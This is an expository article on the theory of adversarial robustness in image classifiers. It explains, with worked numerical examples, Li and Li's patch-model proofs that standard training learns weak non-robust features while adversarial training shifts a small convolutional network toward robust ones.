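# Proofs that standard and adversarial training learn different features

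## Adversarial examples, adversarial training and the patch model of data

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. In the best-known cases, changing each pixel of a photograph by a few brightness levels, too little for a person to notice, makes the classifier mislabel an image it had labelled correctly. The usual defence is adversarial training, which trains the classifier on altered inputs instead of the originals and produces new ones at every step. This defence is only partly effective. It is much less clear why ordinary training leaves networks so fragile and what adversarial training changes inside them. Since 2021, a group of theorists has studied both questions using small networks and artificial data. This setting is simple enough that they can follow gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small adjustments to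 a network's weights to lower its training loss, and prove what the network ends up relying on.

### Errors, radius and the min-max problem

Let $f$ be a classifier and $x$ an input with true label $y$. The clean error is the share of inputs that $f$ misclassifies without any perturbation. The robust error depends on a norm and a perturbation radius $\epsilon$, the largest change in that norm that an attacker may make. It is the share of inputs for which some perturbation $\delta$ with $\|\delta\| \le \epsilon$ makes $f$ misclassify $x+\delta$. It is never lower than the clean error, since $\delta = 0$ is always allowed. Two common norms are $\ell_\infty$, which limits the change to each coordinate, and $\ell_2$, which limits the Euclidean length of the whole change. For images, a common $\ell_\infty$ radius is 8/255, which lets each colour value on the 0 to 255 scale change by at most 8.

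Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put attack and defence into one formula:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

$\theta$ is the weights and $L$ is the loss. The inner maximization is the attack, which searches for the worst allowed perturbation of one input. The outer minimization trains the weights on the perturbed inputs. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so in practice projected gradient descent (PGD) is used to approximate it. PGD starts at a random point within the radius. It then moves every coordinate a small step in the direction that raises the loss, pulls the result back inside the radius if it has left, and repeats these two steps, often ten times. Training then takes one ordinary gradient step on the weights, using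 the perturbed input. Robust error measured with PGD is a lower bound on the true robust error, because a stronger attack might succeed where PGD failed. The proofs avoid this gap by defining robust error over every perturbation within the radius.

### What the theories have to explain

Standard training, meaning gradient descent on the original examples, gives accurate networks that misclassify examples after tiny perturbations. Mądry and colleagues describe efficient algorithms that start from a correctly classified example and find a very close one that the model assigns to another class. A classifier that is both accurate and robust ought to exist, because in real image collections, examples of different classes lie further apart than twice the usual perturbation radius. Yang and colleagues observed this separation in 2020, and much of the later theory relies on it.

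Adversarial training raises a different puzzle. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) continued adversarial training long after robust test error had reached its minimum. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, robust test error fell to 43.2% just after the first cut in the learning rate, then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, even though the robust training loss kept falling. Clean test error fell slightly over the same period. The table gives their results for $\ell_\infty$ attacks at the point of lowest robust test error and at the end of training.

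| Data set | Radius | Robust test error, best → final | Clean test error, best → final |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8/255 | 39.0% → 45.6% | 10.2% → 10.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% → 51.4% | 13.9% → 13.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9% → 78.6% | 47.3% → 45.9% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% → 85.5% | 37.0% → 50.5% |

This is robust overfitting, in which a network has low robust error on the training data but high robust error on new data. A weak training attack does not explain it, since robust error on new data is high even under the attack used in training. Rice and colleagues tried weight penalties and several kinds of data augmentation, but none of these alone did better than early stopping. Larger networks had lower robust error, but the gap between their best and final robust error remained. The one clear improvement came from combining early stopping with additional unlabelled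 images, which lowered robust error on CIFAR-10 to 40.2%, compared with 46.7% for early stopping alone on the same smaller network.

In *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, Li and Li (2025) trained a wide network on CIFAR-10 until it withstood the attack on 99.57% of the training images. They note that on new images, clean accuracy is usually above 80% and robust accuracy near 50%, and they call this combination clean generalization and robust overfitting (CGRO). A CGRO classifier has clean test error and robust training error that vanish as the dimension of the data grows, while its robust test error stays above some constant. The pattern is sharpest on SVHN and CIFAR-10. In Rice and colleagues' ImageNet runs, clean error rose along with robust error (and varied a lot between epochs), so adversarial training does not always produce CGRO.

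### Robust and non-robust features

One influential explanation of the fragility starts from the data. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) considers inputs in which one coordinate agrees with the label 95% of the time, while many others each have a mean shifted only slightly towards the label. A classifier that averages the weak coordinates is right more than 99% of the time, but an attacker who moves each of them against the label by twice its shift reduces accuracy to below 1%. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) generalises this idea. It defines a feature as any function $f(x)$ that returns a number, and calls it useful if $\mathbb{E}[y f(x)]$ is positive, with $y=\pm1$. A useful feature is robust if $\mathbb{E}[\min_\delta y f(x+\delta)]$ is also positive, so that its link with the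 label survives the attack, and non-robust otherwise. To check that such features matter in photographs, Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the CIFAR-10 training images to keep only what an adversarially trained network used. Ordinary training on these images gave good robust accuracy on the original test set. Training on mislabelled adversarial examples also produced accurate classifiers.

In the theoretical work on patches, the two terms have narrower meanings. A robust feature is a class signal too strong for a perturbation within the radius to erase. A non-robust feature is a class signal that all examples of a class share, but that is weak enough for such a perturbation to erase or reverse. Some adversarial examples may involve neither. Ilyas and colleagues conceded that fragility may have other sources, and *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) uses the term "adversarial bugs"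 for examples that exploit a blind spot in one particular set of weights rather than a feature of the data.

### Why linear models were not enough

The natural place to begin a proof is a linear classifier, which predicts the sign of $\theta^\top x$, on a mixture of two noisy clusters, one per class. Here the inner maximization has an exact answer. The worst perturbation of $\ell_p$ size $\epsilon$ lowers the score $y\,\theta^\top x$ by exactly $\epsilon\|\theta\|_q$, where $1/p + 1/q = 1$. Chen, Cao and Gu (2021), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification*, used this to study adversarial training on such clusters, with a small fraction of the labels wrong. Gradient descent turns $\theta$ towards the direction that achieves the largest adversarial margin:

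$$\max_{\|\theta\|_2=1}\;\min_i\;\big(y_i\theta^\top x_i - \epsilon\|\theta\|_q\big)$$

For an $\ell_2$ attack, $q=2$ and the penalty equals $\epsilon$ for every candidate $\theta$ of length one, so it does not change which candidate is best. The best candidate is the ordinary maximum-margin direction, and standard gradient descent on separable data converges to that same direction. The two kinds of training therefore end in the same classifier. Li and Li, who also wrote the CGRO paper, made this their main criticism of the linear results in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024). In those results, standard training already finds the robust solution, so the fragility that the theory was supposed to explain never appears.

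Robust overfitting does not appear either. Chen and colleagues proved that, when the dimension is high enough and the cluster centres are far enough apart, the classifier fits every wrong label in the training set and still has clean and robust error close to the rate of wrong labels, which is the best possible. They contrast this benign overfitting with the robust overfitting that Rice and colleagues observed on images.

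However, this complaint applies only to clusters whose noise is the same in every direction, and the two kinds of training coincide exactly only under an $\ell_2$ attack. For an $\ell_\infty$ attack, the penalty is $\epsilon\|\theta\|_1$, which depends on the direction of $\theta$. *Adversarially Robust Low Dimensional Representations* (2019) points out that if the noise has a general covariance, the best linear classifier can be accurate and yet have robust accuracy close to zero. Tsipras and colleagues also give a linear example in which standard training reaches above 99% clean accuracy but below 1% robust accuracy, while adversarial training reaches about 95% on both.

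But in that example, no classifier is both very accurate and robust. With a strong coordinate that is right 95% of the time, any classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy. High accuracy therefore requires fragility in the example, whereas the separation between classes in real images suggests that accurate classifiers need not be so fragile. The linear work lacked a setting in which an accurate and robust classifier exists and standard training could find it but learns a different one. Linear classifiers are poorly suited to this because gradient descent on separable data converges to a single direction, so there is no other solution it could reach.

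### The patch model

The patch model is one such setting. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li had used data of this form to study why averaging several networks helps, and Li and Li's 2024 paper adapted the model to robustness. An input is a list of $P$ patches, each a vector of $d$ numbers, like tiles cut from a photograph. In a picture of a cat, one or two tiles contain something unmistakable, such as an ear. The rest show fur and background that look like noise to a person, but they may still contain a faint texture typical of cats.

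In symbols, each class $y$ has a robust feature vector $u_y$ and a non-robust feature vector $v_y$, all of length one and at right angles to one another. A patch of an example of class $y$ is either

$$x_p = \alpha\,u_y + \xi_p \qquad\text{or}\qquad x_p = \beta\,v_y + \xi_p,$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the signal strengths and $\xi_p$ is sample noise: random Gaussian numbers, drawn afresh for each patch of each example, that carry no information about the class. The robust signal is strong but rare ($\alpha$ much larger than $\beta$, in few patches). The non-robust signal is weak but present in most patches.

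Li and Li's simulation gives a small example with two classes and 16 patches of 100 numbers each. One patch contains the robust signal $2u_y$, and each of the other fifteen contains the non-robust signal $1v_y$. The noise has standard deviation 0.1 per number, so a noise vector has length about $0.1\times\sqrt{100}=1$, the same as the non-robust signal. The $\ell_\infty$ radius is 1.2, and since the feature vectors lie along coordinate axes, an attacker can shift the amount of any feature in any patch by up to 1.2. This can reduce the robust signal from 2 to 0.8, which is still positive, and the non-robust signal from 1 to −0.2. The margin is thin because the attacker can also add 1.2 units of the other class's robust vector to the same patch. The theorems assume a robust signal strength $\alpha$ far above the radius.

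Some versions of the patch model have no non-robust feature. Li and Li (2025) use a single signal vector, which appears in one patch with a plus or minus sign according to the class, and fill all the other patches with noise. The attack radius is just below the strength of the signal, so an attack cannot remove the signal completely. The lack of a non-robust feature makes this version suitable for studying memorization, the fitting of a training example through its own noise.

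The network is a two-layer convolutional one. It has a set of filters, which are weight vectors of the same size as a patch, and it applies each filter to every patch:

$$F_i(X) = \sum_{r=1}^{m}\sum_{p=1}^{P}\sigma\big(\langle w_{i,r},\,x_p\rangle\big)$$

$F_i$ is the score for class $i$, and the network predicts the class with the highest score. Training changes only the filters $w_{i,r}$. The activation $\sigma(z)$ is zero for negative $z$ and $z^q$ for positive $z$, typically with $q=3$, except that in the 2024 paper it becomes linear above a threshold.

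Unlike a linear classifier, this small network has a second solution. Li and Li give each class one filter and compare two settings. If the filter points along $v_i$ and is long enough, the clean training loss goes to zero but the robust test error goes to one. If it points along $u_i$ instead, both go to zero. Because the clean training loss goes to zero in both settings, which solution training finds has to depend on the path that gradient descent takes.

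### Writing a filter as a sum of amounts

To follow that path, the proofs use the fact that the ingredients of the data are known. The gradient of a class score with respect to a filter $w$ is $\sum_p \sigma'(\langle w, x_p\rangle)\,x_p$, a weighted sum of patches. Each training step therefore adds some multiple of the training patches to the filter, and every patch is a feature vector plus noise. After $t$ steps a filter for class $i$ has, up to small leftovers from its random start and from the other classes, the form

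$$w^{(t)} \approx A^{(t)}\,u_i + B^{(t)}\,v_i + \sum_{j,p} C^{(t)}_{j,p}\,\xi_{j,p},$$

where $\xi_{j,p}$ is the noise in patch $p$ of training example $j$. A problem about thousands of weights shrinks to one about a few amounts: how much robust feature, how much non-robust feature, and how much of each example's noise the filter contains. Li and Li track $A$ and $B$ in the 2024 paper and put everything else into a noise term. In 2025 they track the signal and the noise of each separate training example.

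These amounts determine the errors. A filter with a large $A$ responds to a robust patch with roughly $\alpha A$ on clean data and $(\alpha-\epsilon)A$ under attack, which is still large. A filter with a large $B$ responds to a non-robust patch with $\beta B$ on clean data, but under attack the response falls to $(\beta-\epsilon)B$, which is zero or negative once $\epsilon$ reaches $\beta$. Large noise amounts help only on the training set. Two independent noise vectors in $d$ dimensions are almost at right angles (their inner product is about $1/\sqrt{d}$ of a noise vector's squared length), so a filter that has absorbed the noise of example $j$ responds strongly to that example and hardly at all to a new one.

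The same analysis covers adversarial training as long as the perturbations have a simple enough formula. With a non-linear network, the inner maximization no longer has an exact solution, so both papers restrict the training attack. Li and Li's 2024 paper limits it to a single gradient step. Their 2025 paper lets it move only along the signal vector in the signal patch, so it never changes the noise. Real attacks have neither restriction, and this is one of the simplifications that make the proofs possible but less realistic.

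The method also needs filters that move far from their initial values, unlike work on the lazy regime, where the network is so wide that its weights barely move. Here the power in the activation makes the filters move far. With $\sigma(z)=z^q$, the amount of a signal in a filter grows at each step in proportion to its current size raised to the power $q-1$. For $q=3$, an amount twice as large as another grows four times as fast, if the two signals are equally strong and equally frequent. Small early differences therefore become large, and in the patch model the signals also differ in strength and frequency.

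## Why standard training learns the non-robust feature

Li and Li proved in 2024 that standard training leads this network to the non-robust one of its two possible solutions. They show that although the non-robust signal is weak, it appears in so many patches that together they change the filters faster than the few strong patches do.

### The data and its two conditions

The data follow the two-feature patch model with $k$ classes. To generate an example, Li and Li draw a label $y$ uniformly at random and randomly split the $P$ patches into a set $J_R$ of robust patches and a set $J_{NR}$ of non-robust patches. The strengths $\alpha_p$ and $\beta_p$ may vary by patch, and the sample noise $\xi_p$ has standard deviation $\sigma_n$ in every coordinate.

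Assumption 2.3 of the paper puts two conditions on these strengths. The strength condition is that every $\alpha_p$ is much larger than every $\beta_p$. Li and Li give $\beta_p$ about the same size as the length of a noise vector, $\sigma_n\sqrt{d}$, so a non-robust patch holds as much noise as signal. The perturbation radius $\epsilon$ has this size too. The density condition is that for some power $\tau \ge 0$,

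$$\sum_{p\in J_R}\alpha_p^\tau \;\ll\; \sum_{p\in J_{NR}}\beta_p^\tau .$$

With $\tau=0$, this condition only compares the number of patches of each kind. The theorems take $\tau \ge 3$, which makes the condition much stricter because a high power magnifies the strong patches. With $n_R$ robust patches of strength $\alpha$ and $n_{NR}$ non-robust patches of strength $\beta$, it requires $n_{NR}/n_R$ to be well above $(\alpha/\beta)^\tau$. For example, if $\alpha = 2\beta$ and $\tau=3$, there must be more than eight non-robust patches for each robust patch. If the condition holds at one power, it also holds at every smaller power, so the results cover any activation power $q$ from 3 up to $\tau$.

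### Two networks that fit the training data

Propositions 3.1 and 3.2 of the paper establish the two solutions, with a single filter of length $\gamma$ for each class.

In Proposition 3.1 the filter for class $i$ is $\gamma v_i$. On a clean example of class $y$, the filter for $y$ responds to every non-robust patch, so its score is about $\gamma\sum\beta_p$. Only noise activates the filters of the other classes, so their scores are at most of order $\gamma\sigma_n$. The gap widens as $\gamma$ grows, and the training loss goes to zero (up to terms that vanish as $d$ grows). The robust test error goes to one, because an attacker can replace $v_y$ with another class's non-robust vector in every non-robust patch.

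In Proposition 3.2, the filter is $\gamma u_i$, so the true class gets its score from the strong patches. Since $\alpha_p$ is much larger than $\epsilon$, that score stays of order $\gamma\sum\alpha_p$ under any allowed perturbation. The proof bounds the score of any other class by a term of order $\gamma(\epsilon+\sigma_n)$, which Li and Li assume is much smaller.

### The growth rule

Which solution gradient descent reaches depends on how fast a filter takes up each feature. Leave the noise out for the moment, as Li and Li do in their main derivation, so that a filter of class $i$ is $w \approx A\,u_i + B\,v_i$. It responds to a robust patch with $\alpha_p A$ and to a non-robust patch with $\beta_p B$. A gradient step adds each patch to the filter, multiplied by the slope $\sigma'$ of the activation at that response and by $1-p_i$, where $p_i$ is the probability that the network currently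 gives to class $i$. Along the two feature directions this comes to

$$A \leftarrow A + \frac{\eta}{k}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[(1-p_i)\sum_{p\in J_R}\sigma'(\alpha_p A)\,\alpha_p\Big],\qquad B \leftarrow B + \frac{\eta}{k}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[(1-p_i)\sum_{p\in J_{NR}}\sigma'(\beta_p B)\,\beta_p\Big].$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, and the factor $1/k$ appears because one example in $k$ belongs to class $i$.

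Two simplifications hold early in training. All scores are still close to zero, so $1-p_i$ is roughly constant. The responses are also small enough to lie in the curved part of the activation, where $\sigma(z) = z^q/(q\varrho^{q-1})$ up to a threshold $\varrho$, and the slope is proportional to $z^{q-1}$. Substituting gives

$$A \leftarrow A + c\,A^{q-1}\sum_{p\in J_R}\alpha_p^q,\qquad B \leftarrow B + c\,B^{q-1}\sum_{p\in J_{NR}}\beta_p^q,$$

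with the same constant $c$ in both. The strength of a patch enters $q$ times: $q-1$ times through the filter's response, and once more because a stronger patch adds a longer vector to the filter. This is where the sums in the density condition come from.

This growth is faster than exponential. For $q=3$, the amount $A$ follows approximately $A(t) = 1/(1/A_0 - cSt)$, where $S$ is the sum, and shoots up near $t = 1/(cSA_0)$. Whichever of $A$ and $B$ has the larger product of starting value and sum shoots up first, while the other has hardly grown. The general version is the tensor power lemma from Allen-Zhu and Li's *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning* (2020). It compares the starting values multiplied by $S^{1/(q-2)}$, and a slight lead is enough. When the leading amount has reached a constant size, the other is still within a logarithmic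 factor of its starting value. The lemma requires $q\ge 3$. With $q=2$ both amounts would grow exponentially, and the slower one could grow substantially before the faster one finished.

In Allen-Zhu and Li's data, several features of a class are about equally strong, so the random starting values determine which ones a given network learns. Averaging several networks helps because they have learned different features. In Li and Li's data, the starting values don't determine which feature is learned. The starting weights have the same variance in every direction, so the largest starting value among a class's $m$ filters is about the same for $u_i$ as for $v_i$, of order $\log(m)/\sqrt d$. The outcome then depends on the sums, and the density condition makes the non-robust sum larger.

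The robust feature cannot catch up later. Once $B$ reaches the linear part of the activation, the score of the true class needs only about $\log(d)/\eta$ further steps to reach $\log d$. In the same phase, $A$ would need at least about $d^{(q-2)/2}/\eta$ steps, up to logarithmic factors, just to grow by a constant factor. After that, the loss and $1-p_i$ are nearly zero, and each further increase of $\log d$ in the score takes about $d$ times as long as the one before. The network therefore settles on the non-robust feature while it still classifies badly. *Feature Purification* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2020), an earlier study of adversarial training with two classes, describes a similar phase in which accuracy is still around 50% but the filters have already learned a rich set of features from their random initialization.

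### Theorem 4.3 and its attack

The theorem assumes a large patch dimension $d$, a number of training examples polynomial in $d$, a number of filters that is only polylogarithmic in $d$, a small learning rate and a polynomially long run of gradient descent. With high probability over the training set, the trained network then has four properties:

1. It classifies every training example correctly.
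2. It has learned the non-robust features. If the robust vectors in a new example are replaced by zeros, the network still gives the right label with probability tending to one.
3. Its clean test error tends to zero.
4. Its robust test error tends to one, and a single explicit perturbation is enough to show it.

To build that perturbation for an example of class $y$, pick any other class $y'$ at random and set

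$$\delta_p = -\beta_p v_y + \epsilon\, v_{y'} \;\text{ for } p\in J_{NR},\qquad \delta_p = 0 \;\text{ for } p\in J_R .$$

In every weak patch, this perturbation replaces the signal of the true class $y$ with that of another class $y'$. It stays within the $\ell_\infty$ radius because $v_y$ and $v_{y'}$ lie along different coordinate axes and $\beta_p$ does not exceed $\epsilon$. The strong patches are unchanged. In the cat picture, the ear is still unmistakable, but the filters contain so little of $u_y$ that the ear contributes almost nothing to the score. The score of $y'$ rises to order $\log d$ and all other scores are close to zero, so the network predicts $y'$.

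The recipe does not use the trained weights, so an attacker who knew the data but had never seen the network could follow it. The same perturbation would fool any other network trained in this way. Li and Li suggest that this may help explain why adversarial examples made for one network often work on another.

### Eight against fifteen

Li and Li's simulation has one strong patch and fifteen weak ones, and it uses $q=3$. The robust sum is $2^3 = 8$ and the non-robust sum is $15\times 1^3 = 15$, so the growth rule favours the non-robust feature, which is the one that mainly grew in their standard training run.

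With the other simulation settings, $B$ grows much faster than $A$. For two classes, a learning rate of 0.1 and a threshold of 1, the constant $c$ is $0.1 \times \tfrac12 \times \tfrac12 = 0.025$. Each step adds about $0.2A^2$ to $A$ and $0.375B^2$ to $B$. The largest of 100 random starting values with standard deviation 0.01 is about 0.025. If $A$ and $B$ both start at that value and we ignore noise, $B$ reaches 0.5 after roughly 100 steps, while $A$ only doubles to about 0.05.

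Small changes to the data or the activation reverse the order. The first row of the table shows the simulated setting, and the other rows are calculated from the growth rule.

| Robust patches | Non-robust patches | Power $q$ | Robust sum | Non-robust sum | Favoured feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of strength 2 | 15 of strength 1 | 3 | 8 | 15 | non-robust |
| 1 of strength 2 | 7 of strength 1 | 3 | 8 | 7 | robust |
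| 1 of strength 2 | 15 of strength 1 | 4 | 16 | 15 | robust |
| 1 of strength 3 | 15 of strength 1 | 3 | 27 | 15 | robust |

The second and third rows are close to ties. The largest of 100 Gaussian numbers varies by about 17% from one draw to the next, more than the 14% by which 8 exceeds 7, so the random starting weights could favor the non-robust feature in the second row. Even with equal starts, the result there is less one-sided. $A$ reaches 0.5 after about 190 steps, when $B$ is near 0.15, so the network would learn some of both features.

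The third row uses the same data as the first and changes only the activation. Whether a signal counts as dense therefore depends on the network as well as the images, because the density condition weighs patches by the same power that the activation uses. The all-or-nothing outcome also depends partly on that power. With an ordinary ReLU, whose slope is constant, a filter that responds to both kinds of patch would learn the two features together, in a ratio of 2 to 15 in this example.

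### A real signal, not memorized noise

Every example of class $y$ shares the signal $v_y$, and a network that uses it classifies new clean examples almost perfectly. The sample noise $\xi_p$ plays no part in this, so the theorem is not a result about overfitting.

Li and Li prove separately that a filter's response to any training noise vector stays of order $1/\sqrt d$, up to logarithmic factors, which is its size at the random start. Each noise vector occurs in one patch of one training example, so its contribution to the average gradient carries a factor of $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of training examples, while the signal $v_y$ receives a contribution from every example of its class. In the simulation, with 100 examples, each non-robust vector occurs in about 750 training patches and each noise vector in one. The total gradient update over the whole run is also bounded, because the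 loss falls. By the end of training, the largest amount of non-robust feature in a class's filters has grown to order $\log d$.

### What supports the density condition

The argument so far depends on the weak patches outweighing the strong ones. Li and Li justify this assumption with an informal argument about convolutional networks. With a small kernel, each filter covers only a small piece of the image, and few of these pieces contain anything a person would find informative.

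That is a fair argument for there being more weak patches than strong ones, which is the condition at $\tau=0$. The proof needs the condition at $\tau\ge3$, which is much stricter, and Li and Li justify it only by saying that it simplifies the analysis. A CIFAR-10 image has $32\times32 = 1{,}024$ pixel positions. If one position held the strong signal and all the others held the weak one, the weak signal would have the larger sum only if $\alpha$ were less than about ten times $\beta$. If an ear covered ten positions, the limit would drop below five times.

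There is some outside evidence that weak class signals exist. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) reports them in medical images. It defines a feature as non-robust if a small perturbation makes it correlate with a different class, which is what the attack in Theorem 4.3 does to $v_y$. Networks also learn such signals when a stronger one is available. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* draws attention to one of Ilyas and colleagues' mislabelled training sets, in which the wrong label depended on the original class in a fixed way. The robust features therefore also predicted the new label, but the trained networks still learned the non-robust ones. Neither result measures how many patches carry a weak signal, or how weak it is compared with the strong one. Li and Li's own experiments on photographs track which kind of feature a network uses but do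 not count patches. Later theory has extended the patch framework without settling these questions. For example, *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) uses feature-learning analysis to explain why a highly robust teacher network can fail to make its student robust. Density is also not the only possible source of fragility, since other proofs obtain fragile networks from data with no fragile feature.

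### Where the two conditions collide

A more technical problem concerns the robust alternative. In the appendix, Li and Li fix the number of patches and the strengths as constants. They define "much larger" as a ratio that grows without limit, but a ratio of constants cannot grow. This matters little for Theorem 4.3, because the tensor power lemma needs only a modest lead, but it matters more for Proposition 3.2.

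With the simulation's numbers, an attacker facing a network whose filters point along the robust vectors can cut the true signal to 0.8 and add 1.2 units of another class's robust vector to all sixteen patches. For long filters, the true class then scores about $0.8\gamma$ and the other class about $16\times1.2\gamma = 19.2\gamma$, so the network misclassifies the example. To withstand this attack, the strong patch would need a strength above 20.4. The robust feature's sum would then be about 8,500, against 15 for the non-robust feature, and standard training would learn the robust feature.

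No other choice of numbers avoids the clash. For the non-robust feature to be favoured, $n_R\alpha^q$ must be smaller than $n_{NR}\beta^q$, and since $\epsilon$ is at least $\beta$, it is also smaller than $n_{NR}\epsilon^q$. In the curved part of the activation, the most that the strong patches can add to the true class's score is proportional to $n_R\alpha^q$, while the amount an attacker can add to another class's score using only the weak patches is proportional to $n_{NR}\epsilon^q$. In the linear part, the strong patches gain even less from their strength. The clash does not appear in Li and Li's proof because the proof treats the number of patches as a constant and drops it from the bound on the other classes' scores.

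Another problem with the simulation is that its attack radius is more than half the strength of the robust signal. An attacker can move almost any two examples of different classes to the same point, so no classifier could be robust at that radius.

This weakens the claim that the same network had a robust solution available on the same data, but it does not affect Theorem 4.3, which is about standard training only. The claim about a robust solution still holds against a more limited attacker, who can lower the true class's score but cannot raise another class's. The robust filters then give the true class a score of $0.8\gamma$, while the other class's score stays close to zero. Li and Li use this limited kind of attack in adversarial training, since each training perturbation follows the gradient of the true class's score alone.

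## How adversarial training moves the network to the robust feature

The second theorem in Li and Li's 2024 paper covers adversarial training of the same network on the same patch data. Standard training learned the non-robust feature because that feature grew fastest in the filters. Adversarial training changes the growth rates because the attack weakens the signals in the training patches, and a weaker signal adds less to a filter at each step. A perturbation within the radius can remove all of the non-robust signal but only part of the robust one.

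### One attack step, then one training step

At each step, the attack alters every training input with a single gradient step that lowers the score of the correct class. The network then trains on the altered inputs:

$$\tilde X = X + \mathrm{Clip}_\epsilon\big(-\tilde\eta\,\nabla_X F_y(X)\big),\qquad w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\nabla_w L(\tilde X, y)$$

Here $\tilde\eta$ is the step size of the attack, Clip keeps the change within the $\ell_\infty$ radius, and $L$ is the cross-entropy loss averaged over the training set. The attack increases $-F_y$, which Li and Li call the margin loss. They set $\tilde\eta = d^{c_0}$ for some constant $c_0$ between 0 and 1, which is far larger than the learning rate $\eta$. In their simulation, $\tilde\eta$ is 1,000 and $\eta$ is 0.1.

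This attack is weaker than PGD because it takes a single step and is designed only to lower the true class's score. The distance it moves also depends on the size of the gradient, whereas PGD moves every coordinate by a fixed amount however small the gradient is.

### Theorem 4.4

Under the same assumptions as in the theorem on standard training, and again with high probability, the adversarially trained network has three properties:

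1. For every training example and every perturbation within the radius, the true class has the highest score.
2. It has learned the robust features. If zeros replace the non-robust vectors in a new example, the network still gives the right label with probability tending to one.
3. Its robust test error tends to zero.

The third property covers every perturbation within the $\ell_\infty$ radius, including those the training attack would never produce, and it implies low clean error.

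### How the attack enters the growth rule

Take a robust patch of strength $\alpha$ in an example of class $y$. The gradient of $F_y$ with respect to this patch is a weighted sum of the filters of class $y$, so the attack moves the patch against those filters. If filter $s$ contains an amount $A_s$ of the robust feature, the strength of the patch drops to

$$\tilde\alpha = \alpha - \min\Big\{\epsilon,\ \tilde\eta\sum_{s}\sigma'(\alpha A_s)\,A_s\Big\}.$$

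Early in training, the slope $\sigma'(\alpha A_s)$ is proportional to $A_s^{q-1}$, so the sum grows like $\sum_s A_s^q$. Dividing the loss of strength by $\alpha$ gives the relative damage to a robust patch, and the same calculation works for a non-robust patch of strength $\beta$:

$$D_R = \min\Big\{\frac{\epsilon}{\alpha},\ \kappa\sum_s A_s^q\Big\},\qquad D_{NR} = \min\Big\{\frac{\epsilon}{\beta},\ \kappa\sum_s B_s^q\Big\}$$

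The factor $\kappa$ is proportional to $\tilde\eta$. (Li and Li hide constants and logarithms in it, so it need not be exactly the same in both formulas.) The attacked patches have strengths $\alpha(1-D_R)$ and $\beta(1-D_{NR})$. In the growth rule for standard training, the strength of a patch enters $q$ times, and the damage therefore does too. This is Lemma 5.2:

$$A \leftarrow A + c\,A^{q-1}\sum_{p\in J_R}\alpha_p^q\,(1-D_R)^q,\qquad B \leftarrow B + c\,B^{q-1}\sum_{p\in J_{NR}}\beta_p^q\,(1-D_{NR})^q$$

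The attack follows the gradient of the filters, so it can weaken a feature only to the extent that the filters already respond to it. The radius $\epsilon$ also limits the fraction of a feature that the attack can remove, to at most $\epsilon/\alpha$ for the robust feature and $\epsilon/\beta$ for the non-robust one. The first limit is well below 1 and the second is at least 1, so only the non-robust signal can disappear completely.

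### The two phases

At the random start, each filter's component along any feature is only about $1/\sqrt d$, up to logarithmic factors. For $q=3$, the sum of the cubes of these components is about $d^{-3/2}$. Since $\tilde\eta$ is smaller than $d$, the attack does almost no damage, and the non-robust feature grows faster at first, as it does in standard training.

$B$ stops growing when $\sum_s B_s^q$ reaches about $1/\tilde\eta$. At that size, the attack removes the whole non-robust signal from each patch. If $B$ grew further, the attack would make the signal negative. The activation is flat for negative inputs, so the filter would learn nothing from those patches.

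At this point the robust feature has hardly grown. In standard training it would hardly grow any further, because the non-robust feature has already brought the loss close to zero. Adversarial training computes the loss on attacked inputs, where the non-robust patches now add almost nothing to the score of the true class. The loss therefore stays high and the robust feature keeps growing, at a rate at least $(1-\epsilon/\alpha)^q$ times its unattacked rate. Eventually $A$ enters the linear part of the activation and raises the attacked score to about $\log d$. The loss then becomes small and training almost stops.

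Li and Li put the final amount of non-robust feature at about $d^{-c_0}$, up to logarithmic factors. Their stopping condition gives a larger value, because if the cubes of the $B$ values add up to $d^{-c_0}$, the largest $B$ is about $d^{-c_0/3}$. Both values tend to zero as $d$ grows, so the conclusion still holds, but the larger one shrinks slowly. With $c_0 = 0.3$ and $d = 10{,}000$, it is still about 0.4, compared with around 9 for the robust feature.

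### The running example at radius 1.2

Without an attack, the robust and non-robust sums for the simulated data are 8 and 15. A full-strength attack of radius 1.2 shrinks the robust patch from 2 to 0.8, which is 0.4 of its original size. The robust sum therefore drops to $8\times0.4^3 = 0.512$. The formula gives a slightly negative non-robust sum, but the flat part of the activation makes it zero. The robust feature no longer competes with the non-robust one, but it grows about sixteen times more slowly than it would without an attack.

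The table gives the two sums for other radii, assuming the attack has reached full strength.

| Radius | Robust sum | Non-robust sum | Favoured feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 15 | non-robust |
| 0.2 | 5.83 | 7.68 | non-robust |
| 0.3 | 4.91 | 5.15 | non-robust |
| 0.5 | 3.38 | 1.88 | robust |
| 1.0 | 1 | 0 | robust |
| 1.2 | 0.51 | 0 | robust |

The order switches at a radius of about 0.32, long before the attack can erase the non-robust signal. An attack removes a larger fraction of a weak signal than of a strong one, and cubing magnifies the difference. For radii between 0.32 and 1, however, the non-robust feature also keeps growing, so the network could learn some of both features.

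### The simulation

Li and Li trained this network using both methods for 1,000 full-batch steps, with 100 filters per class. In standard training, the non-robust feature dominated throughout. In adversarial training, the network mainly learned the non-robust feature until about step 150, and it reached perfect clean test accuracy while its robust test accuracy was zero. After that, the non-robust feature grew much more slowly, and the robust feature and robust accuracy started to rise.

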